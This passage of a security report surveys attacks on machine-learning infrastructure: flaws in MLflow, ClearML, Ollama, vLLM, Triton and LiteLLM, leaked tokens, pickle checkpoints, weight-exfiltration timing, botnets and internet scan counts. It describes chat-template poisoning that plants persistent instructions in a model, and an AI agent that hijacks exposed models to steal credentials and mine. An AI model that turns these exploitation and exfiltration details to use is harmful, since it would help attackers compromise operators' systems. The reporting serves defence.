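The record also includes CISA's rating of the technical impact as "partial", which may be why agencies got two weeks to patch, compared with three days for the Ray browser flaw. The rating is fair for the MLflow server, since the attacker doesn't take it over, but it barely reflects the damage if the stolen keys are the ones the tracker uses to read every checkpoint in the store.

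Sources differ on who was exposed. The CVE record covers all versions before 3.15.0 and describes the webhook feature as open to anyone. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, limits the flaw to versions from 3.3.0 onwards and adds that an attacker would need a valid account if MLflow's password login is on. Operators of versions before 3.3.0 still have reason to upgrade, because those releases have other flaws.

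Version 3.15.0 of the tracker fixes the flaw. Operators who ran an exposed server should also replace its credentials and check the cloud account's logs for use of the old ones. Limiting the tracker's storage role to the buckets it needs and requiring the newer version of Amazon's metadata service help protect against similar flaws. The newer version makes the caller first fetch a session token, using a type of request that a forged webhook normally can't send.

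Storage keys kept in environment variables instead of the metadata service could also be stolen, through CVE-2026-4035, a flaw in MLflow's gateway to outside model providers. A user could enter the name of an environment variable where the gateway expected a provider's key, and MLflow would send the variable's value to an address the user had chosen. According to Rapid7, any logged-in user could do this, or anyone on a default server without a login, and the variables could include the credentials for the artifact store. MLflow fixed the flaw in version 3.11.0.

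### Earlier flaws in MLflow and ClearML

The registry's source field had led to vulnerabilities since at least 2023. MLflow let a user register a model version with a path on the server's own disk as its source, then returned the files at that path on request. An outsider could use this to read configuration files and any keys in them. MLflow's maintainers tried to reject suspicious paths, but researchers kept finding paths that the check missed. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mlflow package* lists seven entries from 2024 that describe variations on this problem. In 2026, a researcher found that versions up to 3.9.0 skipped the check for entries marked as prompts.

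The maintainers should have asked whether a remote user should be able to name a location on the server's disk at all, but they only checked how the location was written. The setting that limits sources to an approved pattern comes closer to addressing that question.

MLflow's optional login also had gaps. Its configuration file came with a default administrator password, which an attacker could use on any server whose operator hadn't changed it. In versions up to 3.9.0, the login didn't protect some newer parts of the server, including an interface for submitting jobs. If the operator had enabled that interface and approved a job for it, an attacker could start that job without a password. Marimo's login likewise didn't protect its terminal, and Ray's developers could make the same mistake whenever they add a web service.

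In early 2024, the security company HiddenLayer reported six flaws in ClearML, another open-source tracker. The component that stores files had no login, so anyone who could reach it could read, change or delete artifacts. ClearML's client software loaded certain artifacts as pickle files, which can run code when opened. An attacker could therefore replace one of these artifacts and run code on the machine of the next researcher to open it. The open-source server also stored users' passwords in plain text in its database. HiddenLayer found these flaws by studying the software and did not report attacks on ClearML users.

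### Leaked tokens

Many teams use a hosted tracker such as Weights & Biases, so they have no server of their own to misconfigure. An outsider then needs a researcher's access token to get in. Researchers publish these by accident when they paste a token into a script to start a run and later upload the script to GitHub.

In 2025 the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets from the fifty private AI companies on a Forbes list and found working ones from 65% of them. Many were not in the current version of any file. Wiz also searched old versions, deleted copies of projects, and employees' personal accounts, which companies' own scans often miss. The secrets included tokens for Weights & Biases and Hugging Face. One Hugging Face token, in a deleted copy of a project, gave access to about a thousand private models. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to the companies failed to arrive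 or got no answer.

In late 2023, the security company Lasso found more than 1,600 valid Hugging Face tokens on GitHub and Hugging Face. Of these, 655 gave write as well as read access, and some belonged to the organisations behind the Llama, Bloom and Pythia models. For an openly published model, write access is more dangerous than read access, because the weights are already public and thousands of people load them.

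Both searches measured what an outsider could have opened. Neither shows that a thief did so, though a thief with a valid token would look much like the researcher who owned it. The access a token gives depends on the account and on how the team uses the service. Weights & Biases can store checkpoints itself or only record their location in a company's own bucket. In the second case, a stolen token reveals the path, but the thief still needs a storage key. Hugging Face tokens can now also give access to general storage. MLflow's instructions for keeping artifacts there explain how to use a token to create storage credentials with the same permissions.

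The owner of a leaked token has to revoke it, because deleting it from the file leaves a copy in the project's history. Tokens that expire after a few days and cover only one project limit the harm from leaks nobody notices.

### Shared folders and checkpoints that run code

On many clusters an intruder needs none of this, because every user can read the shared folder that holds the checkpoints. Linux commonly creates files that any user can read but only the owner can change. That suits a university group sharing datasets, but on a company cluster it lets an intruder who compromises an intern's notebook copy the flagship model.

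The underlying network file systems often assume the network is trusted too. NFS is a common way to share folders between Linux machines. In its traditional mode, the file server accepts each machine's report of which user is making a request, so an intruder with administrator rights on one node can claim to be the owner of the checkpoints. Stronger identity checks, usually through Kerberos, take effort to run on a cluster where jobs last for weeks. A simpler measure is to mount the folder with the valuable weights only on the nodes that need it, which would normally exclude the notebook servers.

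If checkpoints are in pickle format, write access to their folder is more dangerous than read access. An intruder can replace the latest checkpoint with a file that contains their own code. When the cluster restarts a failed job from that checkpoint, the workers load the file and run the code with the job's credentials. MLflow had a similar vulnerability before version 3.11.0. Any user of the system could change the contents of some of its temporary folders, including ones on shared NFS storage. MLflow put models there in cloudpickle format, which Ray also uses, before loading them.

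Nine of GitLab's 2024 entries for MLflow describe unsafe deserialization of uploaded files. Eight concern models from scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow and other libraries, and the entries list every version from a certain release onwards as affected. The problem is hard to fix in MLflow because the danger lies in the file format, and MLflow has to open files that its users made with those libraries. PyTorch has reduced the risk by loading files in a restricted, weights-only mode by default since version 2.6.

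With Hugging Face's safetensors format, loading the weights themselves does not run code from the file. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header, followed by the header, which lists the name, type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The numbers come next, and the loading program only copies them into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the format and its software in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

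A stored model is usually a folder, and safetensors covers only part of it. A training checkpoint may also record the position in the dataset, the learning-rate schedule and the state of the random-number generators, and teams often save these with pickle. Some models run only with their own Python code, which the loading library fetches from the same place as the weights if the user agrees. One MLflow flaw let an attacker put commands in the file that lists a model's required software packages. MLflow copied that list into a command when it deployed the model, so an attacker could have taken over the server even if the weights were safe.

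Converting old pickle files is also risky because the converter has to open them. In 2024 HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could use a malicious model to take over Hugging Face's conversion service and propose changes to other people's models. Conversion should run on an isolated machine with no credentials.

A safe format such as safetensors also doesn't prove where the weights came from. An intruder who alters the weights so that the model misbehaves on certain inputs can save the result as a valid safetensors file. To detect this, the team has to sign each checkpoint when saving it and check the signature before loading it. The format also doesn't make theft harder, since anyone who can read the file has the weights.

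### How long a theft takes

A checkpoint's size is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) times the bytes stored for each. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter takes up 140 GB. A line of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 MB per second, so copying the model takes about 19 minutes.

A full training checkpoint is larger. If it stores each weight and two optimizer values at 32 bits each, it takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 840 GB, and copying it over the same line takes about 1.9 hours. A thief who only wants to use the model can leave out the optimizer state and round the weights to 16 bits before copying them. Rounding to 4 bits, as hobbyists do to run large models on small machines, gives a 35 GB file at some cost in quality. Unfinished weights are also valuable, and intruders took some from the inference company Fireworks AI.

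An operator can slow all of this down by limiting traffic from the cluster to the outside:

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 47 minutes | 7.8 hours |
| Weights at 16 bits | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 3.1 hours | 31 hours |
| Full training checkpoint | 840 GB | 1.9 hours | 19 hours | 7.8 days |

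At 1 Gbit/s, a thief finishes copying the weights before most security teams would have read the alert. At 10 Mbit/s, copying the 16-bit weights takes more than a day. A bandwidth limit only delays the theft, so it does little good unless someone is watching for long, steady transfers to unfamiliar addresses.

The limit has to apply to the whole cluster. If each of 100 nodes may send 10 Mbit/s, an intruder who controls them all, as the ShadowRay attackers did on some clusters, can split the file and send it at a combined 1 Gbit/s. A daily allowance is harder to get around than a speed limit. If the cluster may send only 1 GB a day to addresses outside an approved list, the 140 GB copy would take 140 days, and even the 4-bit version would take five weeks.

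Such a tight allowance is realistic for only some machines. A training node has little reason to send anything to the open internet, and its uploads can go to one approved store. Researchers' notebooks are harder to restrict, because people use them to move datasets and publish results. An inference server has to answer customers, but text replies are small. At 5,000 tokens a second and about four bytes per token, a server produces 1.7 GB of text a day. The formatting around each piece of a reply can multiply that volume many times, so an operator has to measure normal traffic before setting a limit.

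None of these limits applies to a thief who has the store's own credentials. With a key taken from the cloud's metadata service through MLflow, or found in a leaked script, he can connect to the cloud bucket from anywhere and download the files without using the cluster's network. The provider's connections are also much faster than 1 Gbit/s. At 10 Gbit/s, the 16-bit weights take under two minutes to download. If he has an account with the same provider, he can have it copy the files from the company's bucket to his without sending them over the internet.

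The limit for that route has to be set on the bucket. Cloud providers let a customer refuse requests from outside its own network, even with a valid key, and forbid copies to other accounts. The network rule would block an outsider who found a key on GitHub. An intruder still inside the cluster can use the key, but must then send the data out through the cluster's own connection, where the outgoing limit applies.

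## Management interfaces of inference servers

The operator of an inference server can't close it off as completely as a training node, because customers, or at least the company's own programs, have to reach it. They need only the part that takes a question and returns an answer, but most inference servers also have a management interface, meant for the operator to load, list, replace or delete models. On several popular servers both use the same network port, so a firewall rule that lets customers in may also let them manage the models.

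### What the servers offer, and to whom

Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, is the simplest case. Anyone who can reach its port can query the stored models, download others, create variants, and copy or delete what is there. According to Ollama's documentation, the local interface requires no login, and people sign in only to publish models, download private ones or use the company's cloud. The default address protects the interface by accepting connections only from the machine Ollama runs on, but changing one setting removes that limit. Ollama's container image comes with the setting already changed so that programs outside the container can connect.

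vLLM is built for heavier use and listens on every network address of the machine by default. Operators can set an API key, but vLLM's maintainers warn them not to rely on it alone. The key covers only web addresses that begin in certain ways, and many other sensitive functions on the same server ask for nothing. A developer mode, which is off by default, adds a call that runs any named internal function on all the workers.

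TorchServe, an older server for PyTorch models, handles requests and management on separate ports, so a firewall can apply different rules to each. Triton, NVIDIA's server, uses one port but loads or unloads models only if the operator starts it in a mode that allows this. SGLang, an alternative to vLLM, has management functions that the others lack. It is popular for reinforcement learning, where a training program keeps sending the server new weights.

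| Server | Management functions | Login by default | Default address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | List, download, create, copy, publish and delete models | None | The machine itself; all addresses in the container image |
| vLLM | Load and remove adapters if the operator allows it; internal functions in developer mode | None; an optional key covers part of the server | All addresses |
| TorchServe | Register and remove models, change the number of workers | A token, since 2024 | The machine itself; all addresses in the 2023 container image |
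| Triton | Load and unload models if the operator allows it | None; the operator can require a key for chosen functions | All addresses |
| SGLang | Replace weights in place, load adapters, sample current weights | None; an optional key | The machine itself |

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Companies often train one on their own data and load it on top of a public model, so the adapter may be the only private part of the model.

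### Reading the weights

Ollama can upload a whole model to a registry. Its own site requires users to sign in, but a model's name can include the address of another registry. A stranger can therefore have an open server send a private model to a registry they run. An 8-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits, a common size on such servers, is about 4 GB and takes about half a minute to send at 1 Gbit/s. Oligo Security reported this as a flaw in 2024. Ollama's maintainers disagreed and advised operators to put the server behind a proxy that exposes only the functions users need.

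vLLM, TorchServe and Triton have no such function. SGLang can return some values of a named weight, which lets developers check that an update arrived, but that is a slow way to copy a model. A thief who wants the weights from these servers usually has to read files or memory, or run code.

CVE-2026-7482, a 2026 flaw in Ollama, could let an attacker read the server's memory. A model file begins with a list of its tensors and their sizes, which Ollama did not check against the data in the file. If an attacker uploaded a file that declared more data than it contained and requested a quantized version, the server read past the end of the data and wrote the adjacent memory into the new model. The attacker could then push that model to their own registry and extract the memory contents, which could include environment variables, API keys and other users' conversations. The attacker couldn't choose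 which memory was read, so the flaw was more useful for stealing secrets than weights. Version 0.17.1 fixed it.

### Replacing the weights

An intruder has more ways to alter a model than to copy it. On an open Ollama server, an intruder can delete a model and create another under the same name. On a vLLM server that allows it, they can swap an adapter. SGLang can load new weights into a running model without changing the file on disk, so checking the file later won't reveal the alteration. Restarting the server restores the original weights, which would remove both the alteration and the evidence.

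An attacker can change a model's behavior without touching its weights by rewriting its chat template, the pattern of text that a server wraps around each conversation before the model reads it. In August 2026 Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents, that let a malicious web page do this (CVE-2026-65105). On Windows, NemoClaw made Ollama reachable from outside the machine, and the page got in through DNS rebinding, which also worked against Ray's dashboard. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes the result as persistent instructions planted in the model. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that these instructions affect every later conversation and that the agent software running on top of the model can't detect them.

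eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes a demonstration by researchers, with no victims. NVIDIA released a patch. A signature on the weights alone wouldn't have caught the poisoning, because the weights were genuine. A team would also have to sign the template and settings, and check them on the running server.

### What the software trusted

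Oligo's ShellTorch report of October 2023 is the best-known early example of an exposed management interface. TorchServe's developers described its management port as reachable only from the local machine, but the container image opened it on all network addresses without a login. By default, the server also fetched models from any URL a caller supplied (CVE-2023-43654). Because a TorchServe model comes with its own Python code, an attacker who registered a model could run code on the server. A library that TorchServe used to read configuration files also had an unsafe deserialization flaw.

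In version 0.8.2, TorchServe's developers updated the library and added a warning for operators who leave the list of permitted addresses open. They held operators responsible for choosing where models come from, much as Anyscale did with Ray. In 2024 they required the token by default. They have since stopped maintaining TorchServe, so it gets no further fixes.

The Triton exploit chain that Wiz published in August 2025 didn't need a management interface. Triton runs Python models in a separate process and exchanges data with it through shared memory, which both can read and write. To speed up large inputs, Triton also lets a client on the same machine send the name of its own shared region instead of the data. Wiz found that an oversized request produced an error message containing the name of Triton's private region. Because Triton didn't check who owned a region, an attacker could submit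 that name, read and write the private region, and from there take over the server.

Triton's developers assumed outsiders wouldn't learn the name of an internal shared memory region, so the server didn't check whether a client was allowed to use it. NVIDIA fixed the flaws (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) in version 25.07. Wiz said an attacker could steal the models or alter their answers, but reported no attacks.

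An error message also helped attackers in a vLLM flaw, CVE-2026-22778. Operating systems load programs at random positions in memory so that attackers can't predict where the code is. vLLM's reply to a broken image revealed a memory address, which cut the possible positions from billions to about eight. An attacker could then run code by sending a video that overran a decoder's memory. Setting an API key didn't prevent the attack, because the server offered the same functions at a URL that didn't require the key. Version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw.

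Another vLLM flaw from early 2026, CVE-2026-22807, affected models that include their own Python code. Some versions ran part of that code before checking whether the operator had agreed to run it. The attacker had to get the operator to load his model, but the attack could work whether or not the server was exposed to the internet. Version 0.14.0 fixed the flaw. vLLM has had several other flaws in the messaging between its workers.

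GPUStack, which deploys models across a pool of GPU machines, had a flaw that gave anyone administrator rights when a reverse proxy ran on the same host, according to Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026). Many operators put such a proxy in front of a server to add encryption or a login. GPUStack trusted requests from its own machine, and a proxy on that machine makes every visitor's request look local. CISA has listed the flaw as exploited. Version 2.2.2 fixes it, but Suriq also advises operators to revoke API keys they don't recognise and replace their cloud secrets, since an intruder may have created keys or copied secrets before the update.

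### Gateways and their keys

Many companies route their programs' model requests through a gateway, which gives every program one address and one format and passes each request on to OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon or the company's own inference server. LiteLLM, the most widely discussed gateway, translates requests for more than a hundred models. It needs a key for every provider it calls, has a master key for administrators, and issues virtual keys to the company's own users. A gateway usually stores no weights, so an intruder there is after keys. The intruder may also reach the company's own inference server if that server accepts management commands from the gateway.

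Two flaws together let an outsider run code on the LiteLLM gateway. LiteLLM can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI programs call services such as databases and chat. LiteLLM's function for testing a tool's settings before saving them ran any command the settings contained (CVE-2026-42271). Using it required a login, but a flaw in Starlette, the underlying web framework, could weaken the login check (CVE-2026-48710). CISA listed the LiteLLM flaw in June 2026, about two months after a fix was available.

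Microsoft (2026) described a LiteLLM intrusion that probably began this way. The intruders first read the environment variables of the gateway process, which held provider keys, the master key and the database login. They sent these out using a method with two fallbacks. They downloaded a program disguised as an ordinary Linux service, removed other people's miners from the machine, and started mining. They then used the stolen login to open the gateway's database, an Azure service separate from the machine, and copied the tables of model settings and virtual keys. To get back in later, they added their own SSH key to a service account.

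In another case the intruders stole provider keys instead of mining. RAGFlow is a program that searches a company's documents for passages a model can use in its answers, and an administrator enters a provider key in its settings. The intruders changed the program to copy each new key as someone typed it in and to restart the copying code whenever RAGFlow restarted. A company that replaced a stolen key would have given them the new one. Microsoft saw signs of probing several days before the intruders ran any code, and a defender could have used that time to respond.

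The third victim ran Kestra, which automates chains of tasks. The intruders probably used a flaw to bypass the login, and then ran their commands through Kestra's normal workflow feature. Kestra could control the other containers on the machine, so the intruders also read those containers' environment variables before starting a miner.

Microsoft recommends keeping provider keys in a dedicated secret store instead of environment variables, and giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit. A secret store would have at least partly blocked the first theft. It protects less against an intruder who runs code as the gateway, because the gateway must be able to fetch the keys, so the intruder can too. The spending limits cap the charges from a stolen virtual key but not from a stolen provider key, which needs its own limit at the provider.

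Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* is based on decoy servers, so it shows what attackers try when they think they have found a victim. One group used LiteLLM's test function to install a miner, deleted the miner's files while it kept running, and returned a valid answer so that the test appeared to succeed. Others used a flaw that Wiz had found (CVE-2026-59822). When LiteLLM's MCP gateway failed to validate a token, it treated the caller as an unrestricted user, so a one-character token was enough.

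Some intruders searched LiteLLM's Python modules for its master key by name. The search probably returned nothing, because the command Wiz published starts a separate Python process, which wouldn't share the running gateway's memory. Wiz, however, writes that they extracted the key from that memory. The search does show that they had studied LiteLLM, since a general password-stealing tool wouldn't know where to look. On servers that still had the default master key, they asked the model to name itself, presumably to learn what the access was worth.

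Twice in 2026, attackers reached LiteLLM's users without attacking their gateways. In March, a group called TeamPCP published two altered versions that stole cloud credentials and keys, as Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* describes. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a master key to an internal tool, then removed the file without revoking the key. In October, an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's code on GitHub and release a version that stole credentials, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports malicious copies on both Docker and the Python package site.

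The October version was available on the package site for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Many downloads come from automatic builds, so the number of victims is probably smaller. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to. A firewall around the gateway doesn't keep out code that the operator installs. Restricting outgoing connections might have stopped that code from sending out the stolen keys, and installing only versions that have been public for a few days would have avoided this release.

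### PoeLLM

The largest known campaign against gateways is PoeLLM, which Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, reported in October 2026. It had infected more than 3,400 servers since April, most of them in the United States and Western Europe. Most appeared to run vulnerable versions of LiteLLM, Ollama and similar AI software, but hundreds ran Gotenberg, which converts documents to PDF, or Gitea, which hosts code. The researchers found the campaign while investigating an attack on an Ivanti mobile-device gateway, because one of the victims had contacted PoeLLM's server.

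The analysed sample entered LiteLLM through the same test function as in Microsoft's case (Markovic, 2026, *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers*). From May the operator scanned mainly for the default ports of Gotenberg and LiteLLM. A fix for LiteLLM had been available since April (Tom's Hardware, *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*), so many of these victims could have avoided infection by updating.

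The malware's name comes from a poem on GitHub. The malware reads four words at fixed positions in the poem and uses a built-in dictionary to convert them into the four numbers of its command server's IP address. To move to another server, the operator edits the poem. The page has no links or downloads for a security scanner to flag. Infected machines mine cryptocurrency. They also find and attack new victims, which hides where the attacks originate.

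*PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs as saying that the operator had built "a private army of AI-enabled proxies". The malware can run code on its victims, so the operator could use their models or steal their keys. But English also said that researchers were still investigating whether the operator had achieved anything beyond mining and scanning. The botnet's choice of victims suggests that the motive is simply mining, since they include a PDF converter, which has no models or provider keys but has a processor that can mine.

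### Mining, borrowed models and the missing thefts

Smaller cases show the same preference. In June 2026 the security company Darktrace detected a cryptominer on a LiteLLM server that gave access to Amazon's AI models, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). Cybernews found 98 servers running OpenWebUI, a chat page for self-hosted models, with no login. Intruders had compromised 45 of them, and another 33 showed signs of compromise. Some had carried miners and credential-stealing programs for over a year, according to TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers*.

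Attackers also use the models themselves, a practice security companies call LLMjacking. Sysdig described an intruder who connected his hacking tool to an open Ollama server in June 2026 without exploiting any flaw. A self-hosted model has no quota or invoice, and his tool made hundreds of requests. Zenity Labs caught three operators doing much the same on its decoys between March and May, two of them with automated tools for breaking into systems. Others sell the access. Techzine reported on a campaign in which one party scanned for open AI services and others checked and marketed what it found. The campaign involved 35,000 attack sessions on decoys in December 2025 and January 2026.

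Attackers can combine these uses. In *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*, Markovic (2026) reports on an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The agent also searches for new victims using computing that the current victim pays for.

Most visitors to exposed inference servers, however, don't use the models. In *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, Lenhard (2026) describes 14 decoys posing as LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers, which the fraud-detection company Vectoral ran for four weeks from late October. The decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate text. About three quarters of the requests were for inventory information, such as a list of the server's models. That list would be useful to someone buying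 access or looking for a model worth stealing.

Security companies have warned of weight theft from these servers. Cisco Talos named model extraction among the dangers when it found more than 1,100 open Ollama servers (TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online*), and Elastic's detection rule *Ollama API Accessed from External Network* lists model theft first among the risks. But none of the attacks described here includes a confirmed theft of weights. The simplest explanation is that most open Ollama servers hold models that anyone can download free. LiteLLM gateways generally hold no models. Weight theft makes sense where a company serves its own model or an adapter trained on private data.

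Decoys are a poor way to detect the theft of private models, since their operators have no reason to put valuable ones on them. Model lists from real servers are a little more useful. On November 10, 2026, Rapid7 found signs of strangers on 4,209 of 7,675 open Ollama servers. On 1,817 it found models with a bare network address in the name, and took this to mean that someone had loaded them from that address (Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*). That is probably right in most cases, but an intruder who wants to send a model to a private registry first copies it under a name containing the registry's address, which leaves the same kind of entry. An operator who finds such an entry can compare the model's digest, a fingerprint that Ollama calculates from its contents, with those of the operator's own models. A match means that somebody prepared a copy to send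 out.

Attackers can also install miners by getting a server to download a model they control. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis written by Anthropic's model Claude, describes malware that has posed as a model registry in some versions since mid-November. If an Ollama server downloads the fake model, file names in it cause Ollama to write a mining library outside its model folder. The attackers could also have changed which model people were talking to. Wiz reported a flaw of this kind in Ollama in 2024, and version 0.1.34 fixed it, so the attack may work only on older versions.

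Silent model replacement is harder to rule out than theft, because after a successful replacement the model just seems to give slightly odd answers. The NemoClaw case shows that replacement is feasible, at least in a demonstration. Someone who profits from steering answers would want a server with many users and would avoid mining cryptocurrency on it, since an overloaded processor draws attention. Attackers have already shown patience at inference companies. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they stole customers' prompts from three such companies for months before researchers noticed.

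## What internet-wide scans of AI services count

Security companies scan the internet to count the AI services that are open to strangers. Their counts of exposed Ollama servers, made within nine months of each other, range from about 1,100 to about 300,000, mostly because the companies did different things after finding an open port.

### From an open port to a missing login

A scanner sends a connection request to every public address and notes which ones answer. IPv4, the older addressing system, has about four billion addresses, few enough to try them all. IPv6, its successor, has far too many, so scans miss most machines that are reachable only over IPv6.

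Each address also has 65,535 ports. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025), which draws on scans of all ports, found more than a quarter of Ollama servers on ports other than the default. A scan of only the default port misses those servers.

An open port shows that a service is running but doesn't identify it. To identify the product, the scanner sends a harmless request and compares the reply with what the software is known to return, such as a page title or a fixed greeting. A decoy also gives the expected reply, so it can be counted as a real server. A real Ollama server behind a proxy that requires a password may return only a refusal, so the scanner can't identify it and leaves it out. Counts therefore overrepresent servers without a login.

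A scanner confirms that a service has no login by requesting something a login would protect. Ollama's list of models is a good test because, if the list is open, the management functions on the same port normally are too. For Ray, the conclusive test is to submit a job, as the ShadowRay attackers did. Researchers who don't want to run code on a stranger's machine are limited to less conclusive tests, such as reading the job history.

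Many published counts stop before this last step. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet and alerts network owners, distinguishes the stages. Its *Dashboard overview* uses "population" for counts of machines that answer, with no assessment of their security.

On a single day in September 2025, Censys found 21,100 Ollama hosts, more than half of them in one Amazon network. Over 70% of the Amazon hosts offered 49 or more services each, while no host at the German company Hetzner offered more than 26. A host with 49 services is more likely to be a decoy posing as many products than a real server. Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

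It then queried each of these servers about its purpose and its prompt. Only about 1,500 responded to either question, and some of the others may have been too slow or lacked a working model. One response was a Bible verse, and several described helping people with their mental health. These servers may be the back ends of public chat services whose owners want questions from strangers but probably don't want strangers to delete their models.

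The limit of 45 services catches only crude decoys, and a decoy good enough to fool attackers will usually fool a scanner too. The 14 that Lenhard described each imitated a single product, so they would probably have passed as real.

### Why counts of Ollama differ

The lowest count came from Cisco's security group Talos, which searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to Tailscale, Talos found just over 1,100 Ollama servers, most of them within ten minutes, and about 20% had models available. Both this count and Censys' 21,100 are from September 2025.

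Comparing counts made in different ways can suggest growth that never happened. *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) describes a researcher's April 2026 count as a 22-fold increase over the Talos figure. Compared with Censys' one-day count, the increase is about 18%, but those two counts also used different methods.

The number of hosts a scan counts depends as much on the observation period as on the method. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with Censys that The Hacker News (2026) covered in January, counted 175,108 Ollama hosts over 293 days. More than a third appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13%, appeared more than a hundred times and accounted for nearly 76% of observations.

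Many of the brief appearances may be the same machines under new addresses. Internet providers often change the addresses of home connections, and fixed-line telecom networks held 56% of the hosts. Cloud companies also reassign a machine's address when a customer stops renting it. The study recorded 7.23 million observations, or about 24,700 a day. If each host was recorded about once a day, which SentinelOne doesn't state, this roughly matches the one-day count of 21,100 and the April count of 25,000. SentinelOne doesn't describe removing decoys, so the number of genuine servers was probably lower.

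The highest figure, roughly 300,000, is an estimate by Cyera, the security company that discovered the Ollama memory flaw CVE-2026-7482. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026), a guide to patching that flaw, repeats the estimate. The estimate is about twelve times the count from a month earlier, in April, and growth can't explain so large a gap.

Rapid7's scan of November 10, 2026 found only 7,675 servers. According to Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate*, Rapid7 warned that exposure figures should exclude likely decoys. That may be one reason its own figure is so low, so the figure may not mean that owners have been closing their servers.

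The geographic results also vary with the method. Rapid7 found the most servers in Germany, while the SentinelOne study found a little over 30% of hosts in China. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 servers without a login, with more in the United States than in any other country. LeakIX argued that these were cloud deployments and not hobbyists' machines, partly because Amazon hosted so many of them. But Censys had found most of its suspected decoys at Amazon, so some of LeakIX's "production" servers may have been decoys too.

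### Ray and the totals for all AI services

In November 2025 Lumelsky and Elbaz reported more than 230,000 Ray servers on the internet, though the same article also says "over 200,000". Their charts come from Shodan. They acknowledge that some servers were decoys and that they had confirmed only "a portion" as vulnerable or already compromised, but they don't say how many. They put the 2024 total at a few thousand, which would make the growth far more than the tenfold increase in one of their captions. Censys had reported only 315 affected hosts in 2024.

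Oligo's count of Ray servers is also larger than Censys' total for 44 AI products a month earlier. Censys found 164,088 addresses running any of those products in October 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Pogorelec doesn't list all 44, so Censys may have left Ray out. Decoys are another likely explanation, and there is a precedent for this. In early 2024, Shodan showed more than 240,000 hosts that appeared to run Confluence, a company wiki program, but VulnCheck found that far fewer were genuine (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

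Users of Shodan and Censys often can't tell whether a spike in a count comes from a change on the internet or from an error inside the service, so the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, calls both "black boxes." *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) has since made that service somewhat more transparent by describing how its scanning works, so that researchers can use the data soundly. Oligo's figure is best read as the number of addresses that Shodan classified as Ray. The number of open Ray clusters could be a small fraction of it.

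By July 2026, Censys' total for the 44 products had risen 63%, to 267,915 addresses. Nearly 114,000 of them run n8n, automation software that people use to connect AI agents to other services. About 77,000 of the n8n addresses report a version with at least one recent critical vulnerability, but Sabin (2026) notes in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that the findings don't establish whether anyone could exploit them. For example, a version number doesn't show whether a login or a setting blocks an attack.

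An earlier preview by Censys (2026) gave higher totals, about 183,000 rising to 294,000, for 43 products. The final report covered one more product but counted about a tenth fewer addresses in both months. Censys doesn't explain the difference. In August it removed industrial devices that were probably not real from another count in the same preview, and it may have corrected the AI figures similarly. The growth rate was similar, at just over 60% in the preview and 63% in the final report. One company's repeated scans are therefore more useful for showing change than for establishing how many servers exist. In the preview, the number of exposed LiteLLM gateways almost doubled in nine months, and servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, rose by 169%.

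Scan counts can change substantially even over a few weeks. In January 2026, Censys saw two exposed control panels for OpenClaw, a self-hosted AI agent, six days after the first release that included a control panel. By April 7, the count had reached 85,478.

*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a September 2026 count by the company Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (network addresses where a service answers). Only 2% of them had an HTTP login. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, lets a server demand a password before it returns anything. Many programs instead return their own login page, which looks like an ordinary reply. If Mysterium tested only for HTTP logins, some of the other 98% may also have required a password.

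The security company Intruder searched by domain name instead of by address. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, publish the names they certify in public logs. Intruder searched these logs for names beginning with words such as "ai" or "llm" and got just over two million hosts to scan. This method finds services that share an address with other websites but misses the many test servers that never had a domain name.

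| Service | Count | Date | Source and method |
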